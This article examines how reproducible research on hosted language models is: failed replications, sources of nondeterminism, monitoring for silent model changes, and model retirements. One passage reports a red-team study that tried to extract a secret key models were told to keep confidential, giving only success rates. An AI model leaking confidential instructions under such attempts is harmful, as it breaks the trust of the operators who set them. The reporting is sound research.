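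The third study measured how well models write regular expressions, patterns for matching text, and how often those expressions are vulnerable to inputs that make a program hang. Its paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the released code did not, and Angermeir and colleagues used the January 2024 snapshot. The code for scoring the answers was missing, so they rebuilt it from the documentation. With both the model and the scoring code replaced, 21 of 26 scores fell outside their intervals.

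Some of these misses were small. One vulnerability measure was 6.20 in the original study, and the new interval was 5.12 to 6.09. The share of expressions that matched exactly the same strings as the reference fell further, from 11.8% to between 7.5% and 9.2%.

The team notes as partial confirmation that the new scores show the same trends, such as a higher success rate with ten attempts than with one. This is not evidence that the study was reproduced. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so more attempts cannot lower the rate.

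### Two studies with mostly similar scores

*Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (Zhou, Zhang and Lo, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether individual C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. It tested 11 prompts on GPT-3.5, some with random examples from a training set and others with the examples most similar to the function being checked. About two-thirds of the scores that Angermeir and colleagues checked fell inside their intervals.

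Some of those intervals were wide. For the prompt with one random example, the original precision was 75.2% and the interval was 53.1% to 81.5%. The model originally flagged only about 15 functions with this prompt. About 11 of those flags were correct, which corresponds to a recall of 6.0% of the 184 vulnerable functions. If three of the correct flags had been wrong instead, precision would have been 20 points lower. The interval for accuracy was much narrower, at 50.3% to 53.8% around an original score of 51.8%.

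The new runs also left out the results behind the paper's main comparison. Zhou, Zhang and Lo compared the GPT models with CodeBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, which had an accuracy of 60.3%. Only two of the GPT-3.5 prompts beat it, with 61.4% and 62.7%. Angermeir and colleagues excluded both, along with a third prompt, because the code did not handle inputs that were too long. They also left out GPT-4, which the original study had tested on only half the questions, where it reached 75.5% against CodeBERT's 56.0%. The study is therefore partly reproduced, since many individual scores were similar, but its claim that GPT models match or beat CodeBERT remains untested.

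The log parsing study produced the closest match. Xiao, Le and Zhang (2024), in *Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn log messages into templates, such as "Running task 26 in stage 7" into "Running task <\*> in stage <\*>". They set the temperature to zero and named the exact model snapshot, which was still available. Their method uses no solved examples, so there was no selection or order of examples to reconstruct.

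Of the 32 scores, 25 fell inside their intervals and most of the others were close. The largest miss was on logs from Mac computers, where the method originally put 85.7% of messages in the right group and now put at least 91.2% there. The original team's scores also changed between the preprint and the published paper. On logs from OpenStack, a cloud computing system, the preprint gives 100% for the same measure and the published version gives 96.8%. The new interval, 97.1% to 99.0%, lies between the two. Xiao, Le and Zhang may have changed their method between versions, but a difference this small would not matter for most conclusions.

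### What a score outside the interval means

Repeating a study 30 times on one snapshot measures only the noise between runs. A score outside the interval is evidence that the snapshot, the procedure or both changed the result, but the new scores cannot show which, as in the MetaRAG case. Such a score gives no reason to think that the original team made a mistake.

Two snapshots of a model can differ by much more than the noise in either one's score. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time with gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 16.1% with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. An interval calculated from repeated tests of one snapshot would almost certainly exclude the other's score, even though both scores are correct.

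When a paper gives only a model's general name, the choice of substitute could therefore change a team's verdict on the paper. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues repeated a method for detecting hateful posts whose paper said it used GPT-4. The method found 82% of the hateful posts with gpt-4-0613, but only 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview.

A study's conclusion may also still hold when its scores change. In the code translation study, GPT-4's new scores, all above 45%, would still put it first. The second-best model on the same programs, the open-weight StarCoder, scored 33.3% translating from Python and 42.0% from Go. Pan and colleagues also concluded that language models were not yet reliable enough to automate code translation, and the lower scores strengthen that conclusion. In the summarization study, by contrast, the new runs reversed the comparison between the two methods. Angermeir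 and colleagues classify both studies as not reproduced.

### Why most of the code did not run

Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had packages too incomplete to recover. The 18 that looked complete had further faults, and several had more than one:

| Fault | Papers affected, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or modules | 6 |
| Conflicting or unspecified versions of software libraries | 6 |
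| Errors in the code, such as file paths from the author's computer | 5 |
| Models withdrawn by the provider | 5 |
| Missing or incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Another outside service no longer available | 1 |

Model withdrawal is the only one of these problems specific to commercial language models, and researchers in other parts of software engineering already knew the rest well. Withdrawn models affected five papers. The team could still run part of two of them, the summarization and regular-expression studies. The three it could not run each had at least one other recorded fault.

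Model withdrawal still matters because only the provider can restore a model, whereas someone with enough time can often repair a file path or find an old library. The papers in the table were also only about a year old, and more of them will lose their models as OpenAI retires later snapshots.

### Badges and version numbers

Conferences award ACM badges partly to show readers which papers have usable code. The "available" badge means the authors have deposited their artifacts in a public archive. For the "reusable" badge, reviewers must also find the artifacts complete, executable and well documented. Of the 85 papers, 18 had at least one badge, though these were not the same 18 the team tried to run. Angermeir and colleagues count 16 reusable badges, but their figures for the two conferences add up to 15. About a year after the award, eight of these papers had artifacts that were incomplete,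 did not work or lacked adequate instructions.

The team concludes that badges are not a reliable indicator of reproducibility. It also found no link between success and badges, or between success and a stated model version, among the five studies it could run:

| Study | Outcome | Reviewed artifact | Exact model version stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Not reproduced | Yes | No |
| Summarizing code | Not reproduced | No | Disputed |
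| Writing regular expressions | Not reproduced | Yes | In the paper but not in the code |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | Partly reproduced | No | No |
| Parsing logs | Partly reproduced | Yes | Yes |

The entry is marked "disputed" because the team's paper contradicts itself. Its summary table lists the summarization study as having stated a version, but its text says that neither the study's paper nor its code gave one.

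Five studies are too few to show a statistically significant link between any one practice and success. Two of the studies succeeded in part and three failed. If exactly two studies had followed a practice that had no effect, those two would still have been the successful ones with probability 1/10, because there are ten ways to choose two studies out of five. No other pattern would give stronger evidence, so no practice could reach the usual 5% threshold.

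The comparison shows even less about model versions, because stating a version helps only if the second team uses it. The new runs used a substitute in four of the five studies, including the one whose paper named the June 2023 version. Only the log parsing study tests the benefit of naming a snapshot, and most of its scores matched.

Badges look somewhat better across all 85 papers. Of the five papers whose code ran, three were among the 18 with badges and two were among the 67 without. If badges made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three of the five had badges. This is weak evidence that badges identify code more likely to run, and it may be biased because the team chose the ASE papers for their badges.

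A larger review points in the same direction. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers for faults that would hinder reproduction, without repeating the experiments. Two of them had also worked on the regular-expression study. Their counts for 2024 and 2025, when badges were most common, can be combined:

| Papers from 2024 and 2025 | Missing or incomplete code | Unclear version of a model, dataset or library |
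|---|---|---|
| 46 with a badge | 15% | 48% |
| 246 without a badge | 30% | 39% |

Papers with badges had code faults half as often as papers without them. They did nine points worse at specifying versions, though that difference could be chance. Reviewers may overlook missing versions because they check an artifact soon after its authors finish it, when undated model names and unpinned libraries still lead to the versions the authors used. The lower rate of code faults may not be a result of the review, since authors with better code may be more likely to apply for a badge.

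### How often papers report prompts, versions and settings

Eight of the 85 papers identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Fifty gave their prompts, in full or as templates. Only 29 gave the temperature, 14 gave other sampling settings, and 22 explained how they dealt with the limit on input length.

An earlier survey, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), found that papers reported prompts much more often. It reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between November 2022 and October 2023. A third survey, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026), covered 286 papers from ICSE, ASE and another leading conference in the field.

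| | Balloccu and colleagues | Angermeir and colleagues | Korn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 212, from any field | 85, software engineering | 286, software engineering |
| Period | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2022–2025 |
| Gave prompts | 91% | 59% | 70% |
| Provided code or data | 53% | 59% | Not counted |
| Gave the temperature | Not counted | 34% | 46% |
| Gave the model version | 29% | Not reported | 16% |

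The 91% and 59% figures come from different kinds of papers, so the fall does not show that reporting got worse. Balloccu and colleagues searched for papers that evaluated ChatGPT, in fields from medicine to education, and two-thirds of these were preprints. In such papers the prompt is most of the method, and preprints have no page limit. Many software engineering papers describe a larger tool in which a model performs several steps, with prompts that the software assembles as it runs. ICSE and ASE limit paper length, and Angermeir and colleagues included both short and full papers. Korn and colleagues excluded papers under seven pages, which may be one reason their figure is higher. Within their sample, reporting improved slightly over the years.

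The two surveys report similar shares of papers with code or data, but they counted different things. Balloccu and colleagues excluded links to missing or empty repositories and did not try to run the code. Angermeir and colleagues' 59% includes the 15 packages that were too incomplete to recover. Without those, the figure is 41%.

The figures for model versions also depend on what each review counts as a version. Balloccu and colleagues accepted the dates of an experiment if the researchers had used ChatGPT's website, where they could not choose a snapshot. Korn and colleagues required a specific snapshot or date and did not accept "gpt-3.5". In their review of security papers, Evertz and colleagues required enough detail to identify the exact model, including its compression level if it was open-weight. They found that 53 of 72 papers lacked this information throughout, nine more lacked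 it in part, and none mentioned the problem.

Reviewers at these conferences say they want more detail than papers give. Korn and colleagues surveyed people who had served on the three program committees. Of the 89 whose answers they analysed, 82% called the exact model version essential and 69% said the same of the full prompt, although papers give the prompt about four times as often as the version. The respondents were a small share of the 612 people contacted, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Korn and colleagues suggest that some authors do not know that a provider can update a model under the same name, while others may think the differences are too small to matter.

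## Monitoring hosted models for unannounced changes

Naming the exact snapshot, as the log parsing study did, helps other researchers only if the provider does not change that snapshot. OpenAI promised this in July 2023. To test such a promise, a researcher has to distinguish a change in the model from ordinary noise in its outputs, which remains even at temperature zero.

### Why temperature zero leaves some randomness

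A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest probability, because the probabilities themselves vary slightly. A language model computes many long sums for every token it writes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

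*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the main cause of nondeterminism is not, as is commonly thought, the unpredictable order in which the cores of a graphics chip finish their parts of a sum. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. In one of the company's tests, multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix gave a different result when the row was alone than when it was one of 2,048. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at quiet and busy hours. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes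 as the largest source of the problem.

These differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change can then affect which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may diverge because each token depends on the ones before it.

Hardware is another source of variation, since different chips may round differently. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chips, including Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's graphics chips (InfoQ, 2025).

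Software can remove the effect of batching by splitting the sums in the same way for every batch size, though this slows the model somewhat. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a mode that does this. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can turn it on, but API customers depend on the provider to do so.

### How much repeated runs differ

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured the noise in five hosted models. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ten times each with examples in the prompt and ten times each without. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and did all the runs in February 2025.

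The team introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@10 is the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the same text in all ten runs. TARa@10 is the share for which the extracted answer was the same, even if the wording differed. The table gives some of the few-shot results, in percent.

| Model and task | Same text (TARr@10) | Same answer (TARa@10) | Median accuracy | Best possible | Worst possible |
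|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, public relations | 82.7 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, geometric shapes | 25.2 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 72.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0.0 | 7.0 | 31.5 | 75.0 | 3.0 |

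The last two columns combine results from all ten runs, so neither is the score of an actual run. "Best possible" counts a question as correct if the model got it right in at least one run, and "worst possible" counts it only if the model got it right in all ten. The gap between them is the share of questions the model got right in some runs but not others. For Mixtral on college mathematics, that was 72 of 100 questions. The paper's discussion mistakenly presents these 72 points as the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring runs.

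Actual runs differed by up to 15 points, about what independent noise on 72 questions would produce. If each of those questions had an even chance of a correct answer, the score's standard deviation would be √(72 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 4.2 points, and ten runs would typically span about 13 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same task, only five questions switched between right and wrong, so its score could have varied by at most five points.

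Adding solved examples made the output more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others. On geometric shapes, three examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's median accuracy from 15.2% to 59.6%, but the share of identical texts fell from 91.6% to 25.2%. On college mathematics, five examples raised the share of identical texts from 10.0% to 76.0%. Output length may explain the difference, because examples can make a model's answers longer or shorter, and longer outputs varied more in these tests. This would be expected if each extra token is another chance for a near tie.

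Two further results fit the batching explanation. Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs when the team ran it on its own machines without the usual speed optimizations. The team's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more stable than the standard version, possibly because no other customers' requests shared its batches.

Noise can be much smaller when the model doesn't have to generate text. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models understand indirect answers, such as "I have to work" in reply to an invitation. For most models, they compared the probabilities of two sentences that differed only in ending with "yes" or "no". They ran text-davinci-002 without examples on 600 items, using six prompt templates, and repeated the test ten times.

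Across the ten repeats, the average over the templates stayed between 70.25% and 70.58%. For any one template, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.35 points, or about two items. Averages for individual templates ranged from 67.4% to 73.7%, so the choice of template mattered far more than variation between runs. Rounding could affect each item only by reversing a single comparison, but it can change a long answer at any point.

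Ruis and colleagues also recorded when they obtained each result and warned that nobody could reproduce the exact scores once the provider changed the model behind the API.

### What seed and system_fingerprint promised

In November 2023, OpenAI tried to give customers some control over this variation. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes two new API fields. Customers can set `seed` to any whole number to fix the model's random draws at temperatures above zero. With each response, the API returns `system_fingerprint`, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected changes to its systems to alter this code a few times a year. At launch, the feature supported only `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and a GPT-4 snapshot.

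OpenAI said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the fingerprint and all the request settings matched, but its own demonstration produced four different texts in five replies. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using the same seed and a temperature of zero, and all five replies had the same fingerprint. Two of the texts matched up to the word "as", then one continued with scientists and engineers and the other with NASA.

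The demonstration is also weak evidence that the seed makes replies more consistent. OpenAI found these replies more alike than five others generated without a seed at a temperature of 0.7. But these replies were generated at temperature zero, where there are no random draws for a seed to fix, so the lower temperature could explain the whole improvement.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, was more cautious. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that the variation tends to grow when a request allows longer outputs.

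The fingerprint was potentially more useful for reproduction than the seed. A researcher who saved it with every response could later check whether OpenAI had reported a change to the system during an experiment. The researcher could not tell from the fingerprint whether the weights or only the hardware had changed, and had to trust OpenAI to update it.

Both fields still exist, but OpenAI is phasing them out. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, still recommended them for mostly deterministic outputs. By late November, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for this part of the API, marked both as deprecated. The page directs new projects to a newer interface, called Responses, which has no seed setting according to a user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*

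### Detecting a change from a single token

An outside researcher can look for changes by asking a model the same questions every day, but noise in the answers makes small changes hard to see. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead use the log probabilities that some APIs return for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.5 becomes −0.69. The returned values also fluctuate from request to request, but their average stays stable if nothing has changed.

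The method compares two periods:

1. In each period, send the prompt "x" N times. Request a single token of output each time, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves out one of these tokens, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period. Call the averages aᵢ and bᵢ for token i.
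4. Compute the test statistic S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens on the list.
5. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N and compute S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the list has three tokens, with average log probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in June and −0.45, −1.50 and −2.75 in July. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, p = 0.012. A difference this large would be unusual if June and July had the same distribution, so the researcher concludes that something changed.

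To measure the method's accuracy, the team took five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 versions of each with known changes, 290 in all. Some had 1 to 512 steps of extra training. Others had random noise added to their weights or some of the weights removed. To imitate a busy server, the team mixed its test prompts with other people's requests.

The team compared its method with two others. One asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU and compares the accuracy on each one, much as Chen and colleagues had compared snapshots. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of generated text. The team scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gives a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

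| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for one model at the prices the team used for GPT-4.1. The new method is only modestly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it costs about 2,400 times less. A project called DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

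The method was also better at finding small changes. At an AUC of 0.9, it detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for Model Equality Testing. It could also detect a single step of ordinary training. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

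### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one provider. They queried each endpoint hourly for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so there may have been 35 separate events.

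| Provider | Endpoints | Total years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The team asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

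Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still change how it runs the model. A paper that used an open-weight model through another company's API may therefore be as hard to reproduce as one that used a closed model, unless the team reproducing it runs the weights itself.

Monitoring detected no changes at OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company keeps its snapshots stable. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, monitoring OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years should have detected about six changes. If changes occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none is about 0.3%. The result cannot settle the dispute over GPT-3.5's snapshots in 2023, because the monitoring took place two years later.

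Small changes at OpenAI or elsewhere could also have gone unnoticed, because the field test was much less sensitive than the laboratory one. The team had no way to check its alarms, so it ignored p-values and set a high threshold. It compared each 24-hour period with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less probable. A single training step that the method could detect in the laboratory might produce an S far below 1.0.

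### What the tracker cannot see

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. A provider can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

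Checking only the first token misses changes that appear later in an answer. For example, a provider could make a model more likely to stop early when demand is high. A dishonest provider could also recognize the monitoring prompt and treat it differently, although this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere.

An alarm also does not identify the cause, since new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all shift the probabilities. One suspected change at Chutes altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

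A detected change does not necessarily alter a benchmark score. Suppose the most likely token keeps a probability of 0.9 while 19 unlikely ones fall from 0.001 to 0.0003, and tokens outside these 20 make up the difference. The log probability of each unlikely token drops by 1.2, so S is about 1.14 and could trigger an alarm. At temperature zero, the model still writes the same token. A change too small to trigger an alarm could also reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The tracker is therefore best used to decide when to rerun a benchmark, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend.

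### Eighteen months of GPT models on one task

Repeating the benchmark itself measures what researchers care about, but makes the cause of any change harder to identify. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) had models predict a compound's band gap from its chemical formula. The band gap, measured in electronvolts (eV), largely determines whether a material conducts electricity. They used the same prompts and test compounds over the 18 months to December 2025 and measured the root mean square error (RMSE), for which lower is better.

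| Model | Average RMSE | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

The paper's summary combines these figures as "9–43% performance variation". The team traces the highest figure, GPT-4o's, to a change of endpoint on November 20, 2024, which it calls undocumented. However, the paper cites OpenAI's documentation for the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The shift therefore looks like another case of an undated model name being switched to a new snapshot, as happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2023.

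GPT-3.5's 19% is harder to explain. OpenAI had moved the alias gpt-3.5-turbo to its last snapshot in February 2024, before the series began, so a switch of snapshot is an unlikely cause. OpenAI may have modified that snapshot or served it differently, but noise is also a plausible explanation.

RMSE is sensitive to a few bad predictions because it squares the errors. If a model is wrong by 1 eV on each of 1,000 compounds, its RMSE is 1 eV. If ten of those errors grow to 6 eV, the RMSE rises by 16%, to √((990 × 1 + 10 × 36) / 1,000) ≈ 1.16 eV, even though only 1% of the answers changed. The set of compounds scored could also vary, because the team excluded any for which the model gave no readable number in ten attempts.

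Venugopal and colleagues took the most common of ten answers for each compound, which should reduce the noise, but they do not report how much the RMSE varied between repeats on the same day. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the 9% to 19% deviations came from noise and how much from changes at OpenAI. These deviations are also maximums, which tend to grow with the number of measurements even if the model stays the same.

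### Faults in the serving system

A provider can change a model's answers by accident while its weights and name stay the same. Anthropic described three such faults from August and September 2025 in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

- **Routing:** some requests went to servers set up for a different length of prompt. At the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, which took until September 16 to reach all of its own platforms and Google's cloud service.
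- **Corrupted output:** from August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- **Token selection:** a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for TPUs disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

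Users of Anthropic's models had reported worse answers, and some suspected the company of reducing quality deliberately. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the mixture of symptoms, platforms and rates "didn't point to any single cause". Willison's blog post on the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this, but the company's explanation is detailed and embarrassing enough to be credible.

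The effect on a benchmark score would depend on how the misrouted requests were distributed. If 16% of a benchmark's questions went to the wrong servers and accuracy there was ten points lower, the score would fall by 1.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. In tests with long conversations or agents, one team could have had many more affected answers than another team using the same model on the same day.

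Tracking log probabilities could easily miss a fault like this, even on an API that returns them. If 16% of the requests in a 24-hour period are faulty, the averages move by only 16% of the difference between faulty and normal responses. S would exceed 1.0 only if the log probabilities of faulty responses differed from normal ones by more than 6 on average, a roughly 500-fold change in probability.

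Occasional failures noticed by users are weak evidence of unannounced changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and presents this as a sign of a silent change. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, on Anthropic's website, which offers no temperature setting, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference.

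### When the grader changes

An experiment may use hosted models besides the one under test. Researchers who study toxic language often score a model's output with the Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Google retrains it from time to time, and users cannot select an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. An opening counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5. When the dataset's creators scored it in 2020, 21,744 openings were toxic. In February 2023 only 11,676 were, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Just 232 openings went from non-toxic to toxic.

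Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a Stanford benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time. HELM adds new models as they appear and keeps the old scores, so its toxicity ranking mixed results from different versions of the grader. In April 2023 the team rescored the existing outputs of all 37 models. The main measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking.

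Some models changed rank only because others did. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, fell three places although its toxicity score stayed at 0.101. Another OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved the most, rising from 35th to 23rd when its score fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models, at the top of the ranking, changed little. HELM had been running for only about six months.

This is cleaner evidence of drift than the comparisons of model versions, because the texts stayed the same and only the grader could have changed. The problem is also partly repairable. HELM had kept the models' outputs, so anyone could score them all again on the same day, as the team recommends. If a paper publishes only its final scores, readers can't rescore the original outputs, even if the model is still available.

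Rescoring only part of an experiment can create a new error. Many researchers used the 2020 labels to decide which openings were toxic, then scored their models' continuations with the current version. The old "toxic" group includes thousands of openings that the newer version rates as harmless, and models tend to write mild continuations for mild openings. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings as well, the models' measured toxicity rose again, especially for the toxic group. Similarly, if an experiment uses a hosted language model as a judge and that model changes, the baselines copied from earlier papers need new scores too.

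## The withdrawal of Codex and GPT-3.5

Once a provider retires a hosted model, requests to it fail, so researchers can no longer monitor it or rerun old prompts on it. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its Codex coding models on March 23, three days later.

### Three days' notice

Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the decision in the AI Snake Oil article *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts. They thought this was probably an undercount, since it left out work published elsewhere or still in progress. However, some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without using it.

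Kapoor and Narayanan argued that reproducible research requires the exact model used in an experiment, because small changes in a model can have large effects on results. If a second team uses a newer model and gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the cause is the model or a flaw in the original paper. The team repeating the MetaRAG experiments later had this problem. OpenAI advised Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, which Kapoor and Narayanan said was worse in some settings.

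OpenAI responded to the criticism by offering researchers continued access to Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that applicants had to fill in a form and OpenAI decided whom to approve. It was unclear who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take and how many people would be approved. Access would also last only "for a limited period of time", which OpenAI did not specify.

*Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of retired models, lists both March 23, 2023 and January 4, 2024 as shutdown dates for the main Codex model, code-davinci-002. This suggests that OpenAI kept the model running for some users in between, perhaps for about nine months. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for newer models, such as gpt-5-codex, so readers need a paper's date to know which Codex it refers to.

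### The end of GPT-3.5

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that research on GPT-3.5 would be reproducible, because OpenAI's policy at the time was to maintain each snapshot for only three months. But OpenAI kept every GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot for at least 15 months, and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for almost three years. The table gives the dates from OpenAI's record and the dates when Microsoft retired the same models on Azure, its cloud service.

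| Model | OpenAI gave notice | OpenAI shut it down | Microsoft retired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | March 20, 2023 | March 23, 2023, or January 4, 2024 | June 14, 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 and -003 | July 6, 2023 | January 4, 2024 | June 14, 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | June 13, 2023 | September 13, 2024 | February 13, 2025 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | November 6, 2023 | September 13, 2024 | February 13, 2025 |
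| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | September 26, 2025 | September 28, 2026 | Not on its list in June 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 26, 2025 | September 28, 2026 | Not on its list in June 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and the alias gpt-3.5-turbo | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | Not on its list in June 2026 |

OpenAI set the last two shutdown dates in advance and appears to have kept to them. By November 18, 2026, its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any GPT-3.5 model.

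Some researchers lost access before the dates in the table. OpenAI restricted gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to existing users on January 10, 2024, and did the same for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on June 17. A team that had never used a snapshot could not repeat someone else's experiment on it after the restriction, which came eight months before the shutdown for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and three months before for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

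Nobody can now repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of the March and June 2023 models through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024 and GPT-4's March snapshot on March 26, 2026. It scheduled GPT-4's June snapshot to shut down on October 23, 2026, together with the last GPT-3.5 model.

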